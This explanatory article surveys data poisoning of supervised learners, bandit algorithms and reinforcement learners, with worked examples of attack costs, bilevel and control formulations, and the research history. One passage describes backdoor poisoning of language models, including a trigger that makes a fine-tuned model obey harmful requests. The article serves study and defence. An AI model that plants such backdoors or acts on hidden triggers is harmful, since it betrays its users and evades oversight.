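# Training-set poisoning of bandits and reinforcement learners, compared with poisoning of supervised learners

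## What is training-set poisoning, and what data does a sequential decision-maker learn from?

In training-set poisoning, or data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training data so that a machine-learning system learns the model, or the way of acting, that the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe an adversary who controls a subset of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". They regard the attack as applicable to every kind of machine learning, but most research on poisoning concerns supervised learners, programs that fit a rule from inputs to given labels.

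A spam filter is an everyday example of a learner that can be poisoned. Users mark their messages as spam or legitimate, and every week or so their organisation retrains the filter on the new mail, so anyone who can send the organisation an email can add an example to the training set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked a popular filter called SpamBayes this way in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of spam messages that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. If a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam, the word's score is 0. Suppose an attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain an entire English dictionary, and the users correctly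 mark them as spam. At the next retraining, the score of "invoice" rises to 0.83 (SpamBayes then smooths it a little). The scores of thousands of other ordinary words rise too, and the filter starts to throw out legitimate mail.

In the experiments, adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000, about 1%, made the filter useless to most users. That percentage somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages are very long. When attack messages make up 2% of the total, they contain between six and seven times as many words as all the original mail.

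### What a training record contains

The filter's training set is a list of inputs paired with labels, and it exists before training starts. A sequential decision-maker instead chooses an action, observes what follows, learns from that and chooses again. The simplest kind is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and observes only the reward of the arm it chose. A contextual bandit algorithm also receives some information before each choice, such as a patient's medical history. A reinforcement learner faces a harder problem because its actions also change the situation in which it chooses next.

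| Learner | One training record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learner | input, label | text of an email, "spam" |
| Bandit algorithm | arm, reward | headline 3, one click |
| Contextual bandit algorithm | context, arm, reward | reader's profile, headline 3, one click |
| Reinforcement learner | state, action, reward, next state | car's position, turn left, −1, car's new position |

A label gives the right answer for its input, whereas a reward only scores the answer the learner gave. A click on headline 3, for example, doesn't show whether headline 5 would have done better. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the running example of a doctor who sees how patients respond to the treatments they receive, but not how they would have responded to others. The doctor's decisions therefore shape the data. Coverage is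 how often each state and action appears in the data, and a learner has no data for estimating the reward of an action in a state where that action never appears.

### Regret and exploration

Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Suppose one treatment cures 70% of patients and another cures 50%. An algorithm that gives the worse treatment to 100 of 1,000 patients has a regret of 100 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 20 cures. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Its total regret may still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

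Always choosing the arm with the best average so far does not achieve this. If the better treatment fails on its first patient and the worse one succeeds, the algorithm may never return to the better one. The algorithm also has to explore, trying actions that do not look best in order to learn about them. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe this trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that gave the highest rewards in the past and exploring options that might give higher rewards in the future.

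Epsilon-greedy is the simplest way to balance exploration and exploitation. With a small probability ε the algorithm picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. With two arms and ε fixed at 0.1, it keeps choosing the worse arm in about 5% of rounds indefinitely, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes the usual fix, which is to shrink ε at a suitable rate so that regret grows only logarithmically.

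UCB, short for upper confidence bound, explores without tossing a coin. It adds to each arm's average a bonus that is large when the algorithm has tried the arm seldom, and picks the arm with the highest total. In the version that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study, the total for an arm in round t is

average reward + 3σ · √(ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the arm and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. Say σ is 0.1 and it is round 101. An arm with an average of 0.6 over 90 trials gets a total of 0.67, while an arm with an average of 0.5 over 10 trials gets 0.70, and UCB tries the second arm. If the second arm really is worse, further trials shrink its bonus and the algorithm goes back to the first.

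### States, policies and Q-values

The standard model of a reinforcement learner's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state and depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

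The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an MDP with two states, A and B. In either state, the learner can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other for a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving once and then staying forever is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy is to stay, by a margin of 1.

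The second calculation reused the answer to the first, and the Bellman equation turns that shortcut into a general rule. Under the best policy, the Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the next states that might come up:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

Here s and a are the current state and action, R is the reward, P is the transition probability, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Given these Q-values, the best policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

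Q-learning estimates the Q-values from experience without first estimating the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After every step, it moves the entry for the state and action just used part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. In the two-state example, if all entries start at 0 and each update moves an entry halfway, the first "stay" in A raises its entry to 0.5, the second raises it to 0.975, and further repetitions move it towards 10. Since each update uses the learner's estimate for the next state, an error in one entry also feeds into the entries for states that lead to that entry's state.

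A learner can get its experience online or offline. In online learning, it acts with its current policy, uses what it observes to improve the policy, and then acts with the new one. Some online methods learn only from the latest policy's data ("on-policy"), while others, such as Q-learning, can also use data from earlier policies ("off-policy"). Offline learning, also called batch learning, uses a fixed record of past decisions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it as learning without collecting any more data, and name healthcare, education and robotics among the fields where it could turn existing records into policies.

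### What an attacker can change, want and know

An attacker can target any item in a record. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) gives the example of a recommender system in which the user is the state, the recommended item is the action and a click is the reward. Blocking or faking a click changes the reward, and an attack that changes only rewards is called reward poisoning. Raising a teenager's recorded age changes the state (in a bandit problem, the context) and may lead to unsuitable recommendations. Inserting a false item into the list of recommendations changes the action. An attacker can also change transitions, either by rewriting the next state in the record or by altering the environment so that an action actually leads to a different state. Sun and colleagues consider altering the environment often unrealistic,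 because it requires control over the environment. The attacker can also insert whole records, as the spammer did.

An attacker can access these items without accessing the learning algorithm. Jun and colleagues point out that large online services choose arms, collect rewards and update policies on separate machines. The attacker can intervene where one program matches each reward to the arm that produced it, or where the matched records travel to the learning program.

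Attack cost measures how much the attacker changes, normally as the total size of the changes, such as the sum of the absolute differences between false and true rewards. Other measures exist, and results under one do not translate directly into results under another. Sun and colleagues, for instance, limit both the number of training rounds the attacker may alter and the size of the change in each.

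The attacker's aims fall into a few types, which *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates mostly with cars. The crudest aim is general failure, where the car never learns to drive safely. The attacker may instead want the learner to adopt a particular behaviour, called a target policy. For example, a computer opponent in a game could learn to help the player. For a bandit algorithm, the equivalent is a target arm. An attacker can also confine the bad behaviour to a few naturally occurring states, so that the car misbehaves only when it meets a yellow car. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. Backdoors and attacks on a few states are hard to notice because the learner behaves normally almost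 all the time.

Sun and colleagues argue that causing general failure is usually harder than imposing a target policy if the attacker does not know the environment. The attacker must first find out which policy is worst, which is as hard as the victim's own learning problem, and then steer the learner to that policy.

Poisoning attacks depend on what the attacker knows as well as what the attacker can change. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the learning system, and a black-box attacker has little or none. Studies of reinforcement learning define "white-box" differently, however. For Demontis and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything, whereas for Sun and colleagues, the attacker knows the learner's algorithm and current policy but not the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. This difference is large because an algorithm may be public even when its environment,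 such as a financial market, is hard to know. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, and researchers study them mainly to learn the worst damage an attacker could do.

An attacker who poisons a fixed record makes every change before learning begins, while one who poisons online learning can watch the learner and respond. An attack is adaptive if its next change depends on what the learner has learned so far.

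### Test-time attacks, reward shaping and adversarial bandits

A test-time attack, or evasion attack, deceives a trained policy without changing it. Ma and colleagues give an example from the video game Pong, in which the attacker alters some pixels of the screen image so that the program mistakes it for a different state and moves its paddle down instead of up. The program plays as well as before once the attacker stops altering the image. Poisoning changes the policy, so the damage remains after the attack ends. A backdoor attack requires access both during and after training, because the attacker must first plant the behaviour and later present the trigger.

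Reward shaping changes the rewards during training, as reward poisoning does, but a designer does it to help the learner, typically by giving small rewards for progress towards a distant goal. Shaping can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because it was rewarded for approaching its goal and was not penalised for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel, because each step subtracts what the previous step added for arriving in a state. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the learner's actions cannot affect it.

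In the two-state example, let Φ be 0 in A and 5 in B. Moving from A to B now earns an extra 4.5, more than the reward of 1 for staying. But staying in B now reduces the reward by 0.5 each time. The Q-values in A are still 10 for staying and 9 for moving. In B they fall to 5 and 4, so staying remains best in both states.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any change that does not have this form may change the best policy, apart from rescaling. For a particular MDP, other changes can be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. In the two-state example, no potential could raise the reward for moving from 0 to 0.5 and leave the other rewards unchanged, but staying would still be better after that change, by 10 to 9.5.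 If moving earned more than 1, it would become the best policy. An attacker with a target policy needs a change that alters the best policy in this way, whereas a designer who shapes rewards wants the learner to reach the same policy sooner.

Adversarial bandits are the easiest of these subjects to confuse with poisoning, because the problem includes an adversary. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines it as a repeated game. In each round, the adversary assigns every action a loss between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker chooses an action, trying to keep its regret low. The adversary can choose any losses in this range, but the decision-maker actually incurs the loss of the action it chooses. Jun and colleagues distinguish this setting from poisoning on the grounds that the decision-maker still wants to maximise the reward it observes.

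Poisoning makes the observed reward differ from the real one. In the earlier example of two treatments with cure rates of 70% and 50%, an attacker might falsify the better treatment's results until its recorded cure rate is 30%. A good bandit algorithm will soon give nearly every patient the other treatment. Its regret is close to zero according to the recorded results, but it actually loses one cure for every five patients. An algorithm with a guarantee against adversarial losses can fail in the same way, because the guarantee covers only the recorded rewards.

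## Why did most poisoning research study supervised learners?

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers from 15 years of research, says the "vast majority" of the poisoning literature concerns supervised image classifiers. The survey itself concentrates on image classifiers, so its choice of papers isn't neutral, but it also covers other kinds of learning and cites only 12 papers under reinforcement learning. In 2018, Jun and colleagues contrasted a surge of interest in attacks on supervised learners with how little anyone knew about attacks on bandits. A year later, Ma and colleagues wrote that "little is understood" about poisoning a reinforcement learner.

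The gap has since narrowed, at least for backdoors. *TooBadRL* (2025) cites at least six papers on backdoors in reinforcement learners from 2021 to 2025. General surveys have been slower to change. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared their survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, with twelve earlier ones on coverage of traditional machine learning, deep learning and large language models, but included no category for reinforcement learning. The new topic in their survey is language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) likewise leaves reinforcement learning out of its list of the areas that poisoning research now spans: classical machine learning, deep learning, online learning and language models.

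Much of a language model's training also fits the definition of supervised learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. The text provides both the input and the right answer, and the model's predictions don't affect which text it is trained on next. So when researchers turned to language models, much of their poisoning research was still on supervised learning. All of this evidence consists of judgements and citation lists rather than counts of papers, so it shows the direction of the imbalance better than its size.

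### From spam filters to language models

Poisoning research began in computer security. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* traces the first attacks to 2006, when three research groups published them. Early targets included malware detectors, spam filters and programs that look for unusual network traffic. These attacks, such as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, relied on rules of thumb suited to a particular application, and no general mathematical method existed.

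*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attacker who adds one example to the training set and searches for the example that would do the most damage. A support vector machine is a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two classes of examples, leaving a wide gap on each side where possible. The attacker starts with a copy of an ordinary example and gives it the wrong label. The attacker then works out which small change to this example would most increase the classifier's errors on a separate set of examples, makes the change, retrains the classifier and repeats these steps until the errors stop rising.

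Biggio and colleagues tried this on classifiers that told two handwritten digits apart, each trained on 100 images. When the attacker started from a 7 labelled as a 1, the bottom of the 7 gradually straightened until it looked more like a 1. In the example runs for three pairs of digits, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image without these adjustments did much less damage. This was a white-box attack, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what should be expected in practice.

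Backdoor attacks on image classifiers followed in 2017. The attacker pastes a small pattern, the trigger, onto some training images and gives them all the same wrong label, so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with that label. By 2022, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* listed around fifty defences against this one type of attack.

Deep learning also needs more data than developers can easily produce or check, and developers take much of it from the public web. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2023 that an attacker could feasibly alter some of that data, but it was less clear how much would be needed. Earlier studies of language models had assumed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Since larger models train on more text, this assumption implied that they were harder to poison.

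Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training set. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

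The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training tokens would have required about 600 times as much poisoned text.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data. In another experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

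### The two-level optimisation problem

The attack on support vector machines contains one optimisation inside another: the attacker looks for the most damaging example, and for every candidate the learner looks for the best-fitting model. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote this down for a broad family of learners. The attacker turns a clean data set D₀ into a poisoned data set D. The learner then chooses the parameters θ that minimise its loss L, which measures how badly a model fits the data. The attacker's problem is to

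choose D to minimise R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀), where θ_D is the θ that minimises L(D, θ).

R measures how far the learned model is from the one the attacker wants, and E measures the effort the attack takes. This is a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation problem.

One of Mei and Zhu's examples is small enough to work out by hand. The data are the number of days on which Lake Mendota, in the US Midwest, was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A learner fits a straight line to them and finds a slope of −0.1, or one frozen day fewer every ten years. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers until the slope is zero. For a straight line, the learner's part of the problem has an exact solution, and it shows how any set of changes affects the slope:

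change in slope = Σ (year − 1950) · (change in that year's number) / 85,850.

The attacker therefore needs the smallest changes that make the right-hand side equal to 0.1. If size is measured by the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters the numbers for almost every year a little, subtracting up to 5 days before 1950 and adding up to 5 days after it. If size is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters the number for a single year at one end of the record, for example by adding about 172 days to the number for 2000. That is less than the other attack's total of 255 days, but anyone who looked at the data would notice it.

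Most learners have no such formula, but there is a substitute if the loss is convex, which means that it has a single valley and no separate dips. At the bottom of the valley the slope of the loss is zero, so the attacker can replace "θ minimises L" with the equation ∂L/∂θ = 0. Where the equation is smooth enough, it also shows how the learned parameters move when the data change:

dθ/dD = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂D.

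The attacker can then improve the poisoned data in small steps and retrain the model after each one. Mei and Zhu used this method on a data set of 1,600 wines to make alcohol look like the only property that affects a wine's quality. Their attack reached the target model with an effort score of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack.

A fixed data set makes poisoning a single, well-defined problem. All the clean examples exist before training starts, and changing one does not affect which others are in the set. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm can work out the result of training on any candidate data set before committing to it. If the learner is a bandit algorithm that is still collecting data, a false reward can change which arm it tries later. The attacker then has no complete data set D₀ to edit, and later records depend on both the earlier changes and chance.

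Even when well defined, two-level problems are NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that solves all of them. Mei and Zhu's shortcut also requires data that the attacker can change by small amounts, so it does not cover switching a label from "spam" to "legitimate".

### Possible reasons for the imbalance

Ma's (2021) dissertation, *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, comes closest to stating a reason. It describes attacks on supervised learners as "a relatively easier task" because their data points are independent of each other and the two-level problem often has an efficient solution. Attacks on sequential decision-makers are much harder because a change now may affect the data for a long time, and the attacker has to plan for that. Ma's claim is only about difficulty, but it seems reasonable to infer that the difficulty determined what researchers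 studied in the case of bandits and of reinforcement learners that collect their own data.

Mathematical convenience is a weaker explanation for other kinds of learner. Deep neural networks do not have convex losses, and calculating the best attack on one can take a great deal of computing power. Researchers studied them anyway, often using shortcuts such as pasting a fixed pattern onto images. Offline reinforcement learners, which learn from a fixed record, received little attention even though some attacks on them are easy to calculate. Ma and colleagues could still write the attack as a two-level optimization problem, and for a simple learner they reduced it to a convex problem that standard software can solve. The mathematics was available well before 2019, so something else must explain why so little research covered these learners.

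Researchers cite attackers' access to training data as a reason to study poisoning, but not as a reason to prefer supervised learners. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that an attacker usually can't reach an existing database but may be able to supply new examples. Security companies, for instance, collect malware for training from public repositories and decoy computers, and an attacker can send samples to both. Zhao and colleagues add that deep-learning data sets are too large for anyone to check every example.

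By contrast, a reinforcement learner that trains in a simulator may receive no data from outsiders. Its developer owns the program that generates the states and rewards, so an attacker would first have to tamper with the developer's software. This probably made poisoning look like a remote threat to game-playing programs and simulated robots, although this is an inference that these authors do not state. Outsiders can still influence training in a simulator. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a recent supply-chain attack in which the attacker provides some of the agents or parts of the environment used for training.

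Neither point explains why researchers neglected bandits. Companies were already using bandit algorithms to recommend news and choose advertisements when Jun and colleagues wrote, and the rewards were clicks from the public. As Ma notes, a group of malicious users could give a film false ratings so that a system stops recommending it. These learners were about as exposed to poisoning as a spam filter, and the difficulty of the problem better explains why researchers took longer to study them.

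The field's origin in filtering probably mattered too. Spam and malware detectors are supervised learners or close relatives of them, and they face real attackers, so they were natural first targets. Later researchers inherited a definition of the problem in which the attacker contaminates a set of examples and the damage is a higher error rate. The history is well documented, but its influence on later choices is again an inference. This origin also can't explain by itself why the field moved from security software to image classifiers. Poisoning researchers were probably following machine learning as a whole, in which image classification was then a central subject.

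Shared benchmarks are the weakest of the possible reasons. Supervised researchers had standard data sets, including the handwritten digits that Biggio and colleagues used, so a newcomer could test an attack on them without building anything. Software libraries also offered ready-made attacks on supervised learners. But reinforcement learning has standard test problems too, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* reports that few poisoning studies compare attacks and defences on a common benchmark. The survey does mention a large public collection of poisoned and clean models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that collection includes reinforcement learners.

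### From machine teaching to bandits and reinforcement learners

One line of research that led beyond supervised learning began with education. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. This reverses the usual task, in which the data are given and the model is unknown. For example, a geologist teaching students to classify rocks already knows the right categories and has to choose which samples to show.

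A learner can need far fewer examples when a teacher chooses them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold have one label, and numbers above it have the other. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which numbers to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

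The best lesson can even be a false one. Suppose that a learner tries to find the slope of a line through the origin, but its algorithm pulls every estimate towards zero by calculating

slope = x · y / (x² + 1).

Suppose the true slope is 2. A learner shown the correct point x = 1, y = 2 concludes that the slope is 1, so the teacher instead shows it the false point x = 1, y = 4, and it concludes that the slope is 2. An attacker does the same calculation with a harmful target. Mei and Zhu made this connection explicit by treating the attacker as the teacher and the victim as the student.

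Teachers often work with students who learn step by step. The January 2018 overview by Zhu and colleagues included bandit algorithms and reinforcement learners among such students. It proposed research on how a teacher could best lead such a learner to a target policy by changing its rewards, with as little change and as little learning time as possible. If the teacher is hostile, this is reward poisoning. Later that year, Zhu co-wrote with Jun the paper that introduced the attack on bandit algorithms.

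Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, then described both kinds of poisoning in the language of control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. The learner is the system and the attacker steers it. Poisoning a fixed data set is a "degenerate *one-step* control problem", since the attacker acts only once. Against a bandit algorithm the attacker can act in every round, and a simple version of the goal is to minimise the sum, over all rounds, of

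u² + λ · (1 if the learner chose an arm other than the target, otherwise 0).

Here u is the amount the attacker adds to the reward in that round, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to a wrong choice by the learner. The learner has already chosen its arm for the round when the attacker changes the reward, so the attacker incurs the penalty for the change immediately, while any benefit comes through the learner's later choices.

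Ma and colleagues, again including Zhu, continued this line of work in 2019 with an attack on reinforcement learners, and wrote that "Teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent." *Wild Patterns Reloaded* also lists an earlier attack on a reinforcement learner's training, a 2017 paper by Behzadan and Munir on "policy induction attacks" against deep reinforcement learning. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) applies the teaching approach to systems that learn from people's judgements of which of two responses is better.

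## What changes when the learner's actions decide which data it collects?

A false record can do more to a bandit algorithm or a reinforcement learner than to a spam filter, because it can also change which records the learner collects afterwards. But some of the differences researchers describe arise simply because the data arrive one at a time. Arranging learners in four steps, each adding something to the one before, helps to separate these two causes.

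| Learner | Where the next record comes from | What one false record can change |
|---|---|---|
| Batch supervised learner | A data set that is already complete | The model |
| Online supervised learner | The outside world | The model at every later step |
| Bandit algorithm | The outside world and the chosen arm | The model, and which rewards the learner sees |
| Reinforcement learner | The outside world, the current state and the chosen action | The model, which rewards the learner sees, and which states it reaches |

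The same bandit algorithm can fall on more than one step, because the steps describe how the data are produced. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, attacked a contextual bandit algorithm through a fixed log. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe a news website where this could happen. The site chooses articles by a fixed rule during the day and updates the rule at night from that day's clicks. An attacker who edits the log in the evening works on a finished data set, as with a batch supervised learner. The edit still affects the next day's data, because the updated rule shows readers different articles.

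### Online supervised learning

An online supervised learner, such as a program that forecasts share prices, updates its model after each example. Its forecasts do not affect which examples it receives, but the order of those examples affects what it learns. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied classifiers that adjust their parameters slightly after each example to reduce their error on it, so changing one example alters every later version of the classifier.

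Wang and Chaudhuri's attackers knew a whole stream of 400 examples in advance and could change a limited number of them. The best attacks that used the order of the examples did more damage than an attack that ignored it. The best places to attack depended on the attacker's goal and the size of the learner's steps. When the attacker cared only about the final classifier, the attacks concentrated on the end of the stream if the steps stayed the same size or shrank slowly, and on the start if they shrank quickly. Quickly shrinking steps also made the learner more vulnerable, which Wang and Chaudhuri suspect is because the classifier then depends heavily on a few early examples.

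In many applications, it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the whole data stream in advance. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers attackers who know only the data so far and can add examples only at fixed positions. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) also assumes that the attacker does not know future data, but lets the attacker change every example as it arrives. Its formulation of the problem extends to bandits and reinforcement learners.

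### The attacker's problem as control

When data arrive in sequence, the attacker needs a rule for responding to whatever happens. Let h be the history that the attacker has seen up to round t, including the latest true record z. The rule φ turns this history into a change u:

u_t = φ(h_t).

The learner then updates its model θ using the changed record:

θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, z_t, u_t).

The attacker looks for the rule φ that gives the lowest expected value of

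Σ [E(u_t) + λ · R(θ_t)],

where E and R again measure the attacker's effort and the learner's distance from the attacker's goal, and λ sets the balance between them. With a single round, this is the batch problem.

The other three steps differ in where the next true record comes from. For an online supervised learner, it comes from a distribution that nothing in these formulas affects. A bandit algorithm uses its model θ to choose an arm, and the reward comes from that arm's distribution. A reinforcement learner uses its model to choose an action, which also helps determine the next state. In these last two steps, changing one record can alter θ and, through θ, the next record. Zhang (2021) likewise writes in *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* that online learning is harder to protect because the data distribution may depend on the learner's actions and because the learner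 has to explore.

The attacker can often replace the full history with a short summary. For a UCB algorithm with two arms, Zhu's summary has five numbers: how often the learner has pulled each arm, each arm's average reward, and which arm the learner has just chosen. The counts determine how far one false reward will move an average.

### Acting without later data

An online attacker has to choose each change before the later data exist. Zhang and colleagues measured how much not knowing the later data weakens an attack. In one experiment, the learner was a clustering program that estimated the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. They scored each attack over 500 data points by combining the size of its changes with the estimates' distance from the attacker's targets,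 so a lower score meant a better attack.

| Attacker | Score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Looks only at the current step | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead, using past data to guess future data | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

Planning helped the attacker far more than knowing the future data did. The planning attacker made large changes early to move the centres quickly, then needed only small ones to hold them in place. On ten streams of real data, it did as well as the attacker who knew the future data in all seven cases where there was enough computing time to plan 80 steps ahead.

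Zhang and colleagues also proved a loose guarantee. If the attacker's estimate of the data distribution is wrong by a total of ε, the extra cost is at most γ · C · ε / (1 − γ)², where C is the highest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.01, so the experiments are better evidence.

Past data can help an attacker predict future data when the learner has no influence over what comes next, but a reinforcement learner's actions affect the data it collects. Sun and colleagues point out that the later data do not exist until the learner acts, and predicting them requires knowledge of the environment, which an attacker may not have. Prediction is easier with bandits because the attacker can estimate each arm's average reward from the rewards seen so far. Lacking the future data is therefore a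 serious handicap mainly when the victim is a reinforcement learner in an environment that the attacker does not know.

### How coverage sets the price

In an example with two arms, arm A has a true mean reward of 0.6 and arm B has one of 0.5. The attacker wants B to look better than A by 0.05, so it has to change the gap between their averages by 0.15. The size of the attack is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. The example ignores noise and the first few pulls the learner needs to get started.

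If the learner uses a fixed log with 5,000 pulls of each arm, the attacker has to reduce arm A's rewards by a total of 750 to lower their average from 0.6 to 0.45.

Now suppose the learner runs epsilon-greedy online for 10,000 rounds, exploring with probability 1/t in round t. These probabilities add up to about 9.8, so once B looks best, the learner will try A only about five times. The attacker subtracts 0.15 from each of A's rewards and leaves B's unchanged. The changes total about 0.75, a thousandth of the total for the fixed log.

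Some attacks require a larger total change to the rewards when the learner is online. If a fixed log contains 9,995 pulls of A and five of B, the attacker can raise the five rewards from B by 0.15 each, again a total of 0.75. The same approach takes a much larger total change against an online learner, because the learner responds by pulling B. If the attacker stops after five false rewards, three true ones are enough to bring B's average back below 0.6. To keep B on top this way, the attacker has to raise its reward nearly every round, which is why Jun and colleagues lower the other arms' rewards instead.

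| Data | Attack | Rewards changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed log, 5,000 pulls of each arm | Lower A | 5,000 | 750 |
| Fixed log, 9,995 pulls of A and 5 of B | Raise B | 5 | 0.75 |
| Online learner, 10,000 rounds | Lower A | About 5 | About 0.75 |
| Online learner, 10,000 rounds | Raise B | About 9,995 | About 1,500 |

In all four cases, how much an attacker must change depends on coverage, meaning how often each action appears in the data. An attack needs few changes if it only has to alter the rewards of actions that the learner has rarely seen. An attacker who poisons a fixed log cannot change its coverage. An online attacker can, because making action A look bad leads the learner to choose A less often and so collect less data about it.

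The pattern does not depend on adding up absolute changes. For fixed logs, Liu and Shroff minimise the sum of the squared changes. By that measure the cheapest attack adjusts both arms and costs

0.15² · n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of pulls. This is about 56 for the even log and 0.11 for the uneven one.

An online attacker also has to start early. Suppose the learner has already pulled A 5,000 times without interference, rewards cannot fall below 0, and the attacker can change only new rewards. The attacker then has to reduce A's next 1,000 rewards to 0, a total reduction of 600, just to bring A's average down to 0.5. The learner's earlier experience protects it, just as good coverage protects a learner trained on a fixed log.

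### Why a deceived learner may not recover

The learner also stays wrong for longer because it collects little data about A. Suppose the attacker reduces every reward from A to 0 for the first 100 rounds and then stops. A learner that sees both arms' rewards in every round will choose the worse arm until round 600, when A's average climbs back above 0.5. It loses 0.1 in each of those rounds, or 60 in total, which equals the total amount the attacker removed from A's rewards.

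The bandit algorithm from the example gets a reward sample from A only when it pulls A, which it does just two or three times in the first 100 rounds and two or three times in the remaining 9,900. A's average reward will therefore usually stay below 0.5 until the end, and the learner loses about 1,000 in total reward.

The learner that sees everything is an example of prediction with expert advice, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several experts and afterwards sees how well each of them did. It makes a good test, because decisions still come in sequence but do not affect the data. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, proved that a standard algorithm for this problem loses at most an amount proportional to

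(log N) / Δ + C,

where N is the number of experts, Δ is the gap between the best and the second best, and C is the attacker's total change, counting the largest change to any expert in each round. The number of rounds does not appear. However long the learner runs, an attack of limited size does limited damage.

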